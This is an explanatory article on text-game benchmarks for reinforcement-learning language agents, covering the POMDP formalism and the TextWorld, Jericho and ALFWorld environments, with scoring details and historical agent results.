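# Text environment benchmarks for training and scoring reinforcement-learning language agents

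## What a text environment is and how an agent learns in it

A text environment is a simulated world that is described in words and changes in response to typed commands. *Zork*, a commercial adventure game from 1980, is an example made for human players. Machine learning researchers have since built or borrowed such worlds for agents, programs that read the descriptions and write the commands. Today the agent is usually a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Five text environments recur in this work: TextWorld, Jericho, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. Researchers use them to compare finished agents and to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

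In an invented example, the environment prints: "You are in a kitchen. You see a sink, a shelf and a closed cabinet. Your task is to put a clean mug on the shelf." The agent enters "open cabinet" and reads that there is a mug inside. It enters "take mug" and then "put mug on shelf", and reads a brief confirmation after each. The task doesn't end, because the mug is dirty, which the simulator had recorded but which had not appeared in the text. The agent picks the mug up again, washes it in the sink and puts it back on the shelf. The environment then returns a reward of 1 and stops.

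Each text the environment prints is an observation, and each command is an action. The state is the simulator's full record, including the dirt, and much of it stays hidden from the agent. The number is the reward, which is 1 for the last command and 0 for the five before it. An episode is the whole attempt, from the first observation until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions the environment allows. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen.

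### The decision process

Reinforcement learning needs these parts in mathematical form, and the usual form is the partially observable Markov decision process. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, defined a text game as such a process with seven components, (*S*, *T*, *A*, Ω, *O*, *R*, γ). A recent survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), still defines environments for language-model agents in the same way. In the kitchen the components are these:

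- *S* is the set of states. A state is everything that the simulator stores at one moment: the mug is in the cabinet, the cabinet is closed, the mug is dirty.
- *A* is the set of actions, here the commands. (Strictly, Côté and colleagues count each word as an action and build commands out of words, which suits a model that writes one word at a time.)
- *T* gives the transitions: *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. "Open cabinet" leads with certainty to a state in which the cabinet is open. Other games roll dice, so that "go up" might succeed three times in four and otherwise end in a fall.
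- Ω is the set of possible observations, and *O* is the rule that produces one from the new state and the last command. The dirt on the mug never gets through *O*.
- *R* is the reward function, which assigns a number to an action in a state. It gives 1 for putting a clean mug on the shelf and 0 for everything else.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

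"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent tries to learn a policy that maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀ is the reward for the first command. With γ at 0.9, this sum is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the six-command episode above. An agent that washed the mug before shelving it would need four commands, and the sum would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ at 1, the two sums would be equal, so the objective would not favour the shorter episode.

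When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end of an episode and no discount applies, a policy's expected reward equals its probability of success, so maximising one maximises the other, as *Skill0.5* (2026) notes. Researchers then report a success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent fully completed the task. Some environments also reward partial completion, and for these researchers usually report a task score, the average reward on a scale of 0 to 100. A policy can improve on one measure and get worse on the other.

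Partial observability causes the most trouble. An agent that could read the state would need nothing else to choose an action, but one that reads only "You pick up the mug" cannot tell whether to go to the sink or to the shelf, because that depends on whether it has already washed the mug. Côté and colleagues point out that a game may return "taken" for both "take blue key" and "take red apple". The policy therefore has to use the history, so *EnvRL* (2026) writes the policy as π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ), where *h*ₜ contains every observation and action so far.

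In practice, an agent often sees only part of the history. The agents in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) see only the two most recent steps, and *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) also limits the history to a window of recent steps. If the agent saw a mug ten steps ago, that observation may no longer be in its input, however capable the model is. The harness is the code and prompt that connect the model to the environment, including how much history the model receives. Two agents built on the same model can differ a good deal because of their harnesses alone.

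Many papers on language models write *s* and say "state" for the text that the agent reads. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is one example. The shorthand is convenient, but it obscures the fact that two situations can look identical in the text and differ in the simulator, for instance in whether a mug is dirty.

### Why text is hard to learn from

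An agent in a text environment can, in principle, type any string of words, while an agent in a simple video game chooses from a handful of buttons. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Jericho, calculates that a modest vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of those are grammatical commands that the game's parser, the component that interprets typed input, can process. Perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. An agent that typed four-word commands at random would enter one of those hundred about once in 2.4 billion attempts.

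In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) first tried reinforcement learning with an agent that wrote its commands token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). They put the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent made no meaningful progress, and they turned to another method.

One remedy is to give the agent a list of admissible actions, the commands the environment will accept in the current state. *EnvRL* describes choosing from such a list as typical. The list makes the problem much smaller, but it also turns the task into multiple choice and gives the agent privileged information from the simulator's internals that a human player would not have. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *TALES*, a benchmark suite that withholds such help, that leaks of this kind inflate scores and make weak models look close to strong ones.

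Pretraining is the other remedy. Hausknecht and colleagues noted that the agents of their day had no prior knowledge that a chest is something to open rather than eat. A language model learns this from its pretraining text, so it rarely needs to discover by chance that cabinets open. This is probably the main reason ALFWorld is now a standard environment for reinforcement learning, which failed there in 2020.

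Pretraining helps less with sparse rewards. Côté and colleagues estimate that most text games give one positive reward every 10 to 20 steps along an optimal path, and a player who wanders gets them less often. Several games in Jericho's collection give only one reward, at the end, and *9:05* is the shortest of them. A walkthrough finishes it in 22 steps, yet every agent that Hausknecht and colleagues tested on it scored zero. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that has earned a reward, so an agent that never earns one has nothing to learn from.

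Even when an agent succeeds, it has to work out which of its actions helped, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Feng and colleagues note that an ALFWorld episode can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, and a single reward of 1 at the end does not show which of the 50 commands led to success. Environment designers can reduce this problem with intermediate rewards. TextWorld can reward an agent for each step that brings it closer to the goal, and *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) gives each task between 2 and 15 optional subgoals for the same purpose. However, these rewards build in the designer's idea of a sensible route.

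### Three ways to obtain a policy

The quickest way to build an agent is to prompt a pretrained model. The harness inserts the task and recent observations into the model's input and takes the next command from its output. The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, do not change, so anything it works out in one episode is lost before the next unless the harness saves it. The instruction can be very short. Cui and colleagues tell the model little more than that it is playing a text-based game, should aim for the highest score, and can try "help" when stuck.

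Imitation learning does change the model's parameters. It starts from demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of a person or a hand-written program performing the task, and adjusts the model to make the demonstrated actions more probable. For this purpose, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, collected 1,012 human shopping sessions containing 9,558 choices of what to click. According to *Agentic Critical Training*, the main limitation is that the model learns which action the demonstrator took in a given situation, but not how much better that action was than the alternatives.

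A second limitation, which ALFWorld exposes, is that expert demonstrations seldom include the situations a clumsy learner gets into. Shridhar and colleagues therefore let their agent act for itself and had a rule-based expert supply the right action wherever the agent ended up, a method known as DAgger. In rooms it had not seen in training, the agent completed 22% of tasks, against 9% for an agent that learned from fixed recordings. Both figures are low by present standards, but the comparison is fair because the two agents shared an architecture and the same kind of expert.

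Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The current policy plays an episode, the environment returns rewards, and the training algorithm makes the actions in that episode more likely if it went better than expected and less likely if it went worse. Methods differ in how they set the expectation. Yao and colleagues trained part of the model to predict it, while the methods now common for language models compare several attempts at the same task. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

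WebShop provides an early comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning on the same task. Imitation alone reached a task score of 59.9 and a success rate of 29.1%. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 62.4 but lowered the success rate to 28.7%. The agent's episodes became about half as long, and it chose product options such as size and colour less accurately. Training had raised the average reward, which can increase even when the rate of full success falls. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage did worse than a fixed rule that searched for the instruction text and bought the first result. The model was small and could not write its own search queries, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning is still common, however.

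### Training use and scoring use

The same environment, sometimes with identical code, can be used for training or scoring. Rewards change the policy during training, but during scoring the policy stays fixed and the researcher only records the rewards. Readers need to know what an agent trained on to interpret its score. *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) distinguishes between agents tested on the one game they trained on, on a set of games they trained on, and on games they have never played.

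Jericho's initial results mix the first and last of these. One learning agent practised each game for 1.6 million interactions and collected 10.7% of the available points, averaged over its last hundred practice episodes. NAIL, a program with hand-written rules for exploring, collected 4.9%. It played each game once, without practice and without the list of valid actions that the learning agent had. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the first measures how well an agent can master a particular game and the second measures how well a program copes with an unfamiliar one.

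Current work is divided in a similar way. Cui and colleagues use TextWorld, Jericho, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld only to score models that other organisations have already trained. Feng and colleagues train on ALFWorld and WebShop and report results on the same two benchmarks.

### Why researchers chose text

The most obvious reason to use a text environment is that it takes less computation and work than a 3D one, since it needs no graphics or physics engine. Shridhar and colleagues, who built ALFWorld as a text counterpart to a 3D household simulator, could train on 6.1 episodes per second in text and 0.9 in 3D, and the text version ran without a graphics processor. Text worlds are also easier to build. Jansen (2021) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* that a new object needs a 3D model in a 3D simulator but only a description in text.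 Text environments therefore tend to offer dozens of verbs, while 3D ones offer a few. However, text environments can omit physical constraints. ALFWorld's text version, for example, lets an agent put a large pot into a receptacle too small to hold it.

The simulator can also check the outcome directly. In ScienceWorld, an agent can melt ice by heating it on a stove or over a campfire, or by leaving it on the counter, and the program only has to check whether the ice has melted. A written answer to "how would you melt ice?" would need a grader who could recognise all three methods.

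Reinforcement learning needs automatic scoring because one training run can involve tens of thousands of episodes. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* uses 128 episodes for each of 250 policy updates, or 32,000 episodes in one training run. A human grader who spent one minute on each episode would need more than 500 hours. Yao and colleagues gave automatic scoring as a design goal for WebShop, which calculates the reward with a formula that compares the purchased product with the request.

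The five environments differ in who wrote the tasks and what earns a reward. Step budgets depend more on the study than on the environment. Cui and colleagues, for instance, allow 100 steps in all four of the environments they use.

| Environment | Year | Kind of task | Who wrote the tasks | Form of reward | Usual step budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 2018 | Exploring rooms, finding and using objects | A program, to the researcher's settings | For winning; intermediate rewards optional | 1,000 in the first benchmark, 100 in recent scoring |
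| Jericho | 2019 | Playing interactive fiction | Game authors, for human players | The game's own points | 100 (the first study counted only valid actions) |
| ALFWorld | 2020 | Household chores | A program, from templates and existing 3D scenes | 1 on completion, otherwise 0 | 50 |
| ScienceWorld | 2022 | Elementary science experiments | Researchers, with variations by program | 0 to 1, with credit for subgoals | 100 |
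| WebShop | 2022 | Buying a product that fits a request | Crowdworkers | 0 to 1 at purchase, by closeness of match | 15 in recent training |

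## Text adventure games: TextWorld and Jericho

TextWorld and Jericho both give an agent text adventures to play, and researchers at Microsoft led the work on both. TextWorld generates new games from settings a researcher chooses. Jericho runs existing games written for human players, including *Zork*, and adds the interface a learning agent needs. Most of the agents described here date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than today's language models, so their scores are only of historical interest.

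### How TextWorld generates a game

TextWorld represents a game internally as a list of facts and a set of rules for changing them. Côté and colleagues give the example of a kitchen with an apple in the fridge, where the facts include "the player is in the kitchen" and "the fridge is closed". Each rule has preconditions, which must hold before it can apply, and effects, which hold afterwards. The rules follow linear logic, in which applying a rule can use up a fact. Taking the apple replaces "the apple is in the fridge" with "the apple is in the inventory", so the apple can never be in both places.

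Three rules are enough for a small quest:

| Command | Facts it needs and keeps | Fact it uses up | Fact it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| open fridge | player and fridge in kitchen | fridge closed | fridge open |
| take apple from fridge | player and fridge in kitchen, fridge open | apple in fridge | apple in inventory |
| eat apple | none | apple in inventory | apple eaten |

TextWorld's engine determines what a player can do at any moment by trying every rule with every suitable object and listing the combinations whose preconditions hold. When the fridge is closed, for example, the list includes "open fridge" but not "take apple from fridge". TextWorld can give the agent this list of admissible actions, along with commands such as "look" that only return information.

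The generator can build a quest forwards from a starting state or backwards from a chosen ending. The table shows the backward method when read from the bottom up. The generator places the player in the kitchen and makes "eat apple" the last command. That command needs an apple in the inventory, so the generator creates one there. The player could get the apple with "take apple from fridge", which needs an open fridge with the apple inside, so the generator creates the fridge and moves the apple into it. The player could open the fridge with "open fridge", so the generator closes it. The game starts from this state, and the player wins by eating the apple. Each step reverses a valid rule, so the game always has a solution.

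Each action in a TextWorld quest must depend on the one before it, and the generator rejects circular sequences. These rules prevent pointless steps but make every quest a single chain. Côté and colleagues list this as a limitation because adventure games for people usually combine several sub-quests. Their generator also didn't support characters besides the player or events that happen on their own, such as a door that locks after ten turns. The documentation for TextWorld's *tw-make* command now lists settings for broader quests and for several quests in parallel.

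To build a world around the quest, the generator lays out rooms by a random walk on a grid and scatters further objects evenly among them. A grammar then turns the facts about this world into sentences by filling templates such as "There is a [noun] here. It is [adjective]." The same kind of container may appear as a chest in one game and a cabinet in another. Some adjectives show which objects go together, so a red key opens the red chest. Finally, the generator writes the game in Inform 7, a programming language for interactive fiction, and compiles it into a playable file.

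Researchers control difficulty through the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest, and the presence of doors. They can also vary the language by choosing a theme. The "house" theme produces chatty descriptions of a modern home, while the "basic" theme reduces the vocabulary to names like "stand42". The instructions can describe every step, mention only the last one, or leave the player to work out the goal. One terminal command can generate a game with five rooms, ten objects and a five-step quest, and changing the random seed produces a different game with the same settings.

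The engine has a solution to each game, so it can also supply intermediate rewards. It keeps a list of commands that would win from the current state and updates the list after every move. At the start of the apple quest, the list has three commands. Opening the fridge shortens it to two and earns a positive reward. Closing the fridge puts "open fridge" back on the list and earns a negative reward. Moving an unrelated object doesn't change the list and earns 0. The list need not be the shortest solution, so the rewards can favour a longer route over a shorter one.

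### Coin Collector, Treasure Hunter and the cooking games

Researchers have used the generator to define families of games that share a goal but differ in their details. The simplest is Coin Collector, which *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games* (Yuan, Côté and colleagues, 2018) introduced as a test of exploration. The rooms form a chain, with the player starting at one end and a coin at the other. The game accepts five commands, four for moving and one for taking the coin. A game's level is the length of its shortest solution. Each room on the path has no dead ends attached in easy mode, one in medium mode and two in hard mode, so in hard mode every direction leads to another room.

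Yuan and colleagues rewarded their agent during training for each new observation in an episode, which encouraged it to visit unfamiliar rooms. They tested it without this bonus on games it had never played. After training on 500 easy games at level 10, agents solved new easy games at level 30 almost perfectly. One agent was also nearly perfect on unseen hard games, although it had no memory beyond its previous command.

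When Yuan and colleagues examined the agent's commands, they found that it always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order and turned back at dead ends. This amounts to following one wall of a maze, which works on every possible hard game because the maps contain no loops. The agent did generalise to new test games, but its strategy relied on a property of the generator, and a single loop in the map could have defeated it. The task is still hard for a model that has not been trained on it. In *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark of language models on games, GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts in a 40-room version with a 20-step solution.

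In Treasure Hunter, Côté and colleagues add a choice by placing two objects in a random map and telling the player which one to fetch. Taking the right object earns +1, taking the wrong one earns −1, and either ends the game. A player who finds neither within 1,000 steps gets 0. The 30 levels range from five rooms without doors to 20 rooms with locked doors and containers, where the player may first have to find a key.

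Côté and colleagues tested two text-adventure agents, BYU and Golovin, on 100 new games at each level they reported. The agents' average scores were 0.75 and 0.78 at level 1, but 0.02 and 0.04 at level 20, where they typically used more than 900 steps. An agent that picked at random from the admissible actions averaged 0.21 on the level 20 games, in about 75 steps. Côté and colleagues caution against comparing these results directly, because BYU and Golovin had to compose their own commands.

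The cooking games are the most elaborate of the three. The player must find the kitchen, read a recipe in a cookbook, gather the ingredients, prepare them as directed, make the meal and eat it. The settings, listed in *The Cooking Game* in TextWorld's official documentation, include the number of ingredients, the number of rooms (1, 6, 9 or 12), and whether the player has to open, cut, cook or drop things. The player may need to drop things when the inventory holds only a few items.

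*LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019) gives a simple example. The recipe calls for a red hot pepper, sliced and fried. The room description mentions that the pepper on the counter is already sliced and fried, along with remarks about strange noises and an intriguing smell. The player only needs to take the pepper, prepare the meal and eat it, earning one point for each action. A player who follows the recipe literally and fries the pepper again burns it and loses. The example tests whether the agent has read an object's condition as well as its name.

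### The First TextWorld Problems competition

Microsoft Research ran First TextWorld Problems, a public competition on the cooking games, in the first half of 2019. The training set had 4,440 games, which *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House* (2019) breaks down into 222 types with 20 games each. One type, for example, has three ingredients to find, closed doors or containers, a limited inventory and nine rooms. According to Microsoft Research's *First TextWorld Problems, the competition* (2019), 16 teams actively took part. The organisers held back 222 games for validation and 514 for the final test, with different houses and recipes and some foods that never appeared in training.

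Each agent played every test game ten times, with 100 commands per attempt. It earned a point for picking up a required ingredient, preparing an ingredient correctly, completing the recipe and eating the meal. Teams could request extra information from the game engine, but doing so reduced their score. Requesting room and inventory descriptions and the list of command patterns, for instance, multiplied the score by 0.77.

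Pedro Lima, a data scientist at the consulting company Cognitiva, won with 91.9% of the available points, or 70.8% after the penalty. The second-place agent earned 85.6%, or 65.9% after the penalty.

Lima trained his agent by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. According to his notes, *First TextWorld Challenge*, he used the correct command sequences that TextWorld supplies for training games. He paired each situation with its correct command and up to eight wrong ones, and trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell them apart. During play, the agent filled 31 command patterns with objects from the text, used the model to estimate how likely each command was to be right, and favoured commands it had tried less often in the same situation. It also recorded any command that ended a game early and heavily penalised that command in later attempts at the same game. An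 agent that burned the pepper on its first attempt could therefore avoid doing so on the next nine. The rules allowed this, but it means that the 91.9% result does not measure how well the agent does on its first attempt at a game.

Adolphs and Hofmann, who came second, did use reinforcement learning. They combined it with a separate module, trained on recipes, that identified the remaining steps and produced a short list of sensible commands. In their own tests, averaged over ten runs, the agent earned 69.3% of the points on the test games, well below the organisers' figure of 85.6% for the second-placed entry. DRRN, a standard learning agent also included in Jericho's first results, earned 13.2% when given the full list of admissible actions. Random choice earned 12.8% with that list and 39.6% with a shortened list like the one their agent used, so a good part of the agent's advantage came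 from narrowing the list of commands beforehand.

Microsoft Research concluded that the games did not require much long-term planning, and suspected that Lima's agent had found "a simple yet general strategy". Lima saw "a large gap" between these games and real ones.

### How Jericho connects an agent to a human-written game

Jericho runs existing text adventure games and lets a Python program send commands and receive the replies. Hausknecht and colleagues assembled more than 50 supported games, from commercial titles of the 1980s to later amateur work, in genres that include science fiction, mystery, comedy and horror. For these games, Jericho reads the score after each command and returns any change as the reward. In one *Zork* episode, an agent received 10 points for climbing through a window into the kitchen, 25 for entering the cellar and 4 for taking a painting. All its other commands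 in the published excerpt earned 0. Jericho can also run unsupported games, but it can't read their scores.

The authors of these games never supplied a convenient list of actions, so Jericho extracts command templates from each game. A template is a pattern with up to two blanks, such as "put ___ in ___", and the agent fills the blanks with words that the game recognises. A typical game has about 200 templates and 700 words. If every template had two blanks, the number of possible commands would be

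200 × 700² = 98,000,000.

These 98 million commands are about 2,400 times fewer than the 240 billion four-word commands mentioned earlier. Most are still useless, such as putting the house in the leaflet.

Jericho can narrow the choice further by using the game's internal record of objects, which has the form of a tree. In the opening scene of *Zork*, the mailbox belongs to the field where the player is standing, and a leaflet belongs to the mailbox. If the player takes the leaflet, it moves to the player's branch of the tree. Jericho looks for changes of this kind to identify valid actions, the commands that the game accepts and that alter its world:

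1. It collects the objects within reach, either from the tree or by picking out noun phrases in the text.
2. It saves the state of the game.
3. It fills a template with some of these objects and enters the resulting command.
4. It checks whether the object tree has changed and, if so, adds the command to the list.
5. It restores the saved state and returns to step 3, until it has tried every template with every combination of objects.

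With 200 templates and ten objects, checking every command could take 20,000 trials for a single turn (200 × 10²). *Zork* has 237 templates and 697 words, which allow about 115 million commands. In the opening scene, the procedure reduces these to four (open the mailbox, or walk west, north or south). It can miss a valid action because games record some changes outside the object tree. It also gives the agent privileged information, since a human player can find out whether a command works only by entering it and accepting the consequences.

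Hausknecht and colleagues call such aids handicaps, in the sense of an allowance given to a weaker player. Jericho offers five, all optional:

- a fixed random seed, so that chance events turn out the same way every time
- the ability to save and load the game
- the game's own templates and vocabulary
- the object tree, which reveals where the player and the objects are
- the detection of changes in the world, which identifies valid actions

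The organisers of the TextWorld competition reduced a team's score for using extra information. Hausknecht and colleagues only ask researchers to report which handicaps they used, so agents with similar Jericho scores may have had very different amounts of help.

### DRRN and the first Jericho results

The Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) was the strongest agent in the first Jericho experiments. It takes the list of valid actions and estimates a value for each. One part of its neural network converts the observation into a vector, and another part converts the action into a second vector. A further layer combines the two into a single number, *Q*(*o*, *a*), which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* after observation *o* and then follows its usual policy. The agent picks an action at random, strongly favoring those with high values.

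At first the estimates are worthless. They improve because each step of play allows a check on the one before. If action *a* earns reward *r* and leads to observation *o*′, the error in the old estimate is

δ = *r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*o*, *a*),

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available next. Training adjusts the network to make this error smaller.

Behind the house in the *Zork* episode, the trained agent valued "open window" at 25.55 and every alternative below 20. Opening the window earned no points, but it allowed the agent to go "west" into the kitchen, an action it valued at 28.65. Assuming a discount factor of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 28.65 − 25.55, or about 0.2. The network had learned to value opening the window for the points it led to later, which is how this method handles credit assignment. The agent also showed a weakness when it earned 4 points for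 taking the painting and dropped it on the next turn, although the goal of *Zork* is to collect treasures.

Hausknecht and colleagues compared DRRN with three other agents. TDQN (Template-DQN) chooses from the full set of templates and words instead of a ready-made list. It estimates separate values for the template and for each word, so it can choose parts that do not fit together. For example, "take" and "north" may each look promising, but "take north" is meaningless. TDQN still used the valid-action list during training to guide it toward templates and words worth trying. NAIL, a rule-based program, builds a map of rooms and objects and uses a language model to suggest what to do with them. The random agent picks from eleven commands, mostly directions.

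The results, published in 2019, cover 32 games. Mean completion is the share of each game's maximum score that the agent earned, averaged over the games.

| Agent | Source of its commands | Practice on each game | Mean completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Eleven fixed commands | None | 1.8% |
| NAIL | Hand-written rules and a language model | None | 4.9% |
| TDQN | Templates filled with vocabulary | 1 million steps | 6.1% |
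| DRRN | Jericho's list of valid actions | 1.6 million steps | 10.7% |

These averages hide large differences between games. DRRN earned more than half the points in *Detective*, but the random agent earned nearly a third, because a player can get through most of that game by walking around. In *Adventure*, all four agents finished with the starting score of 36 points out of 350. In *Zork*, DRRN averaged 32.6 points out of 350. No agent scored any points in five of the games, including *Anchorhead*, where the player has to arrange rubbish bins in an alley to reach a second-floor window.

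Hausknecht and colleagues sorted the games into three tiers, "possible", "difficult" and "extreme", by how well they expected learning agents to do. *Acorn Court*, in the first tier, has a 17-step solution. *Zork*, in the second, takes about 400 steps and requires the player to manage a lamp and a limited inventory. The third tier includes *Enchanter* and its sequels, where the player must discover the effects of spells with invented names such as "frotz". Progress was slow for some years. In *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023) put the best result on *Zork* without game-specific methods at around 12% of the available reward, compared with 9% for DRRN in 2019.

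### Generated and human-written games

Gelhausen and colleagues describe the two platforms as complementary. People often find TextWorld's games very easy or even obvious, whereas Jericho's games were designed to challenge and entertain them, so scores on the two platforms can show different things about an agent.

With TextWorld, a researcher can train an agent on one set of games and test it on newly generated ones. The supply of games is practically unlimited, and they can run quickly. *TextWorldExpress* (2022), a faster reimplementation of several of them, simulates about a million steps per second. An agent cannot pass such a test by memorising a particular map or recipe, but it can pass by learning patterns shared by the generator's games, as the anti-clockwise agent did in Coin Collector. New games from the same generator would never have exposed that strategy, because they all lack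 loops. Exposing it would require changing the generator, so Yuan and colleagues proposed maps with loops as a next step.

Human-written games have fewer regular patterns for an agent to exploit. In *Zork*, a trapdoor shuts behind the player, and in many games going north and then south does not lead back to the same room. Each author invents different puzzles, so an agent that does well across many of these games probably has abilities that are not tied to one design. But Jericho supports only a few dozen games, and they never change. DRRN and TDQN were trained on the games they were scored on, and even NAIL's developers had worked with many of the same games while building it.

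Hausknecht and colleagues suggested training agents on a larger collection of unsupported games and keeping the supported ones for testing. Jericho cannot read scores in the unsupported games, so an agent would need a substitute reward there, such as one for reaching new places. This split would not make the test games new to a present-day language model, which may have been trained on their published walkthroughs.

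## Simulated households and laboratories: ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

ALFWorld and ScienceWorld use ordinary physical tasks instead of adventures, and the agent is given its goal at the start. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as washing a cloth and putting it in the bathtub. In ScienceWorld, it does elementary-school science experiments, such as testing whether a fork conducts electricity.

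### How a robot benchmark became a text game

ALFWorld takes its rooms and chores from ALFRED, a 2020 benchmark for simulated household robots. ALFRED runs in THOR, a 3D simulator with 120 rooms, split equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. The robot sees images from its own viewpoint and moves in small steps such as "move ahead" and "rotate left".

Shridhar and colleagues described each scene in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for planning programs. Like TextWorld's own games, a PDDL description consists of facts and rules for changing them. A player standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside becomes four facts:

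at(*player*, *microwave*), in(*mug*, *microwave*), closed(*microwave*), openable(*microwave*)

The TextWorld engine keeps track of these facts with a planning program, and a grammar written for ALFRED's scenes turns them into sentences.

The agent can go to a receptacle (any furniture, fixture or appliance that holds things), open or close it, take an object from it and put an object in it. It can also examine things, switch on a lamp and list what it is carrying. Three commands, "heat", "cool" and "clean", each carry out a whole procedure. A robot in the 3D version has to put a mug in the microwave and start it, but in the text version "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" does both. The agent therefore mostly has to search, and to do a few steps in the right order.

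In ALFWorld, the agent can hold only one object at a time, as *DORA Explorer* (2026) notes, so a chore with two objects takes two trips. Commands must also be worded exactly. After any failed command the game prints "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell whether it misnamed an object or was standing in the wrong place. Of the five frameworks that Cui and colleagues compare, ALFWorld is the only one without informative error messages. It is also the only one in which no action can make the task impossible to finish, so an agent with steps left can always recover.

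### Six types of chore

ALFWorld uses six types of ALFRED task. Shridhar and colleagues left out tasks that involve slicing food or moving things in portable containers such as bowls. They also dropped ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, so the only instruction the agent gets is the goal.

| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
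| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | Heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

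Shridhar and colleagues print in full a clean-and-place game set in a bathroom. The first observation lists 17 receptacles, including six drawers, two sink basins and a countertop, and gives the goal "put a clean cloth in bathtubbasin". The agent has to search for the cloth, because it can see what a receptacle holds only after going to it and, if necessary, opening it.

The player goes to drawer 5, opens it, finds a candle and closes it again. The player then goes to the countertop, which holds two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle, takes cloth 1, goes to a sink and enters "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1". Finally, the player goes to the bathtub, puts the cloth in it, and wins with a reward of 1. This takes nine commands, three of them wasted on the drawer. A player who put the cloth in the bathtub unwashed, or washed it and then ran out of steps, would get 0.

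ALFRED has a more lenient measure, which Shridhar and colleagues also report for their agent in the 3D simulator. It divides "put a hot potato on the countertop" into three conditions: something has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. A cold potato on the countertop meets one of the three and earns 0.33, whereas the text game's reward gives no partial credit.

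Finding the object is often the hardest part. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that ALFWorld starts each object in a random receptacle from those it allows for that kind of object. In one of the paper's games, the agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, which is where the egg started. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 30 of its allowed steps searching the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers, some of which can never hold an egg in ALFWorld. The same model completed the task when it could ask a helper program which places were still possible. Common sense about kitchens helps in many games, but knowing ALFWorld's placement rules helps more, and an agent can learn them by training there.

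### What changes in the unseen games

The seen games repeat combinations of task type, object, receptacle and room from the training set, but the objects are in different places and quantities. For example, a training game might have three pencils in a drawer, while the seen game has two on a shelf. The unseen games always take place in rooms that were not in the training set, with different receptacles and layouts, though the pairing of object and destination may still have appeared in training.

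The unseen games use the same six task types, commands, and templates for goals and replies as the training games. An agent that has learned to find an object, wash it at a sink and deliver it can follow the same procedure in an unseen clean-and-place game, but it has to read a new list of receptacles and search them. Success on the unseen split is therefore good evidence that an agent can cope with new rooms, but weak evidence that it can cope with new kinds of task.

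Every training goal follows one of two templates for its task type, such as "put a clean [object] in [receptacle]". Shridhar and colleagues also tested their agent on goals written by people, which contained 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates never use, including "chill" and "rag". With these goals, the agent's success rate in unseen rooms of the 3D simulator fell from 10% to 3%. Kumar and colleagues kept the rooms and tasks the same but made objects much more likely to start in a few of the allowed places than in the rest. Their agents, which had no training on ALFWorld, did worse than under the original placement rule.

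Having two splits is useful mainly for agents trained on ALFWorld. The rooms in both are equally new to a language model that has only been prompted to play, unless its pretraining text included the games.

### BUTLER's results in text

Shridhar and colleagues trained BUTLER, their ALFWorld agent, on all six task types using DAgger, with a rule-based expert as the teacher. In the text version, BUTLER completed 40% of the seen games and 35% of the unseen ones.

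Both numbers are somewhat inflated. Shridhar and colleagues trained the agent eight times and, for each test set, reported the run that did best on it. They also let the agent try up to five alternative wordings whenever a command failed. The 22% success in unseen rooms mentioned earlier is for BUTLER without these retries. With them, BUTLER reached 37% in that comparison, which differs from 35% because the run was chosen by training scores rather than test scores.

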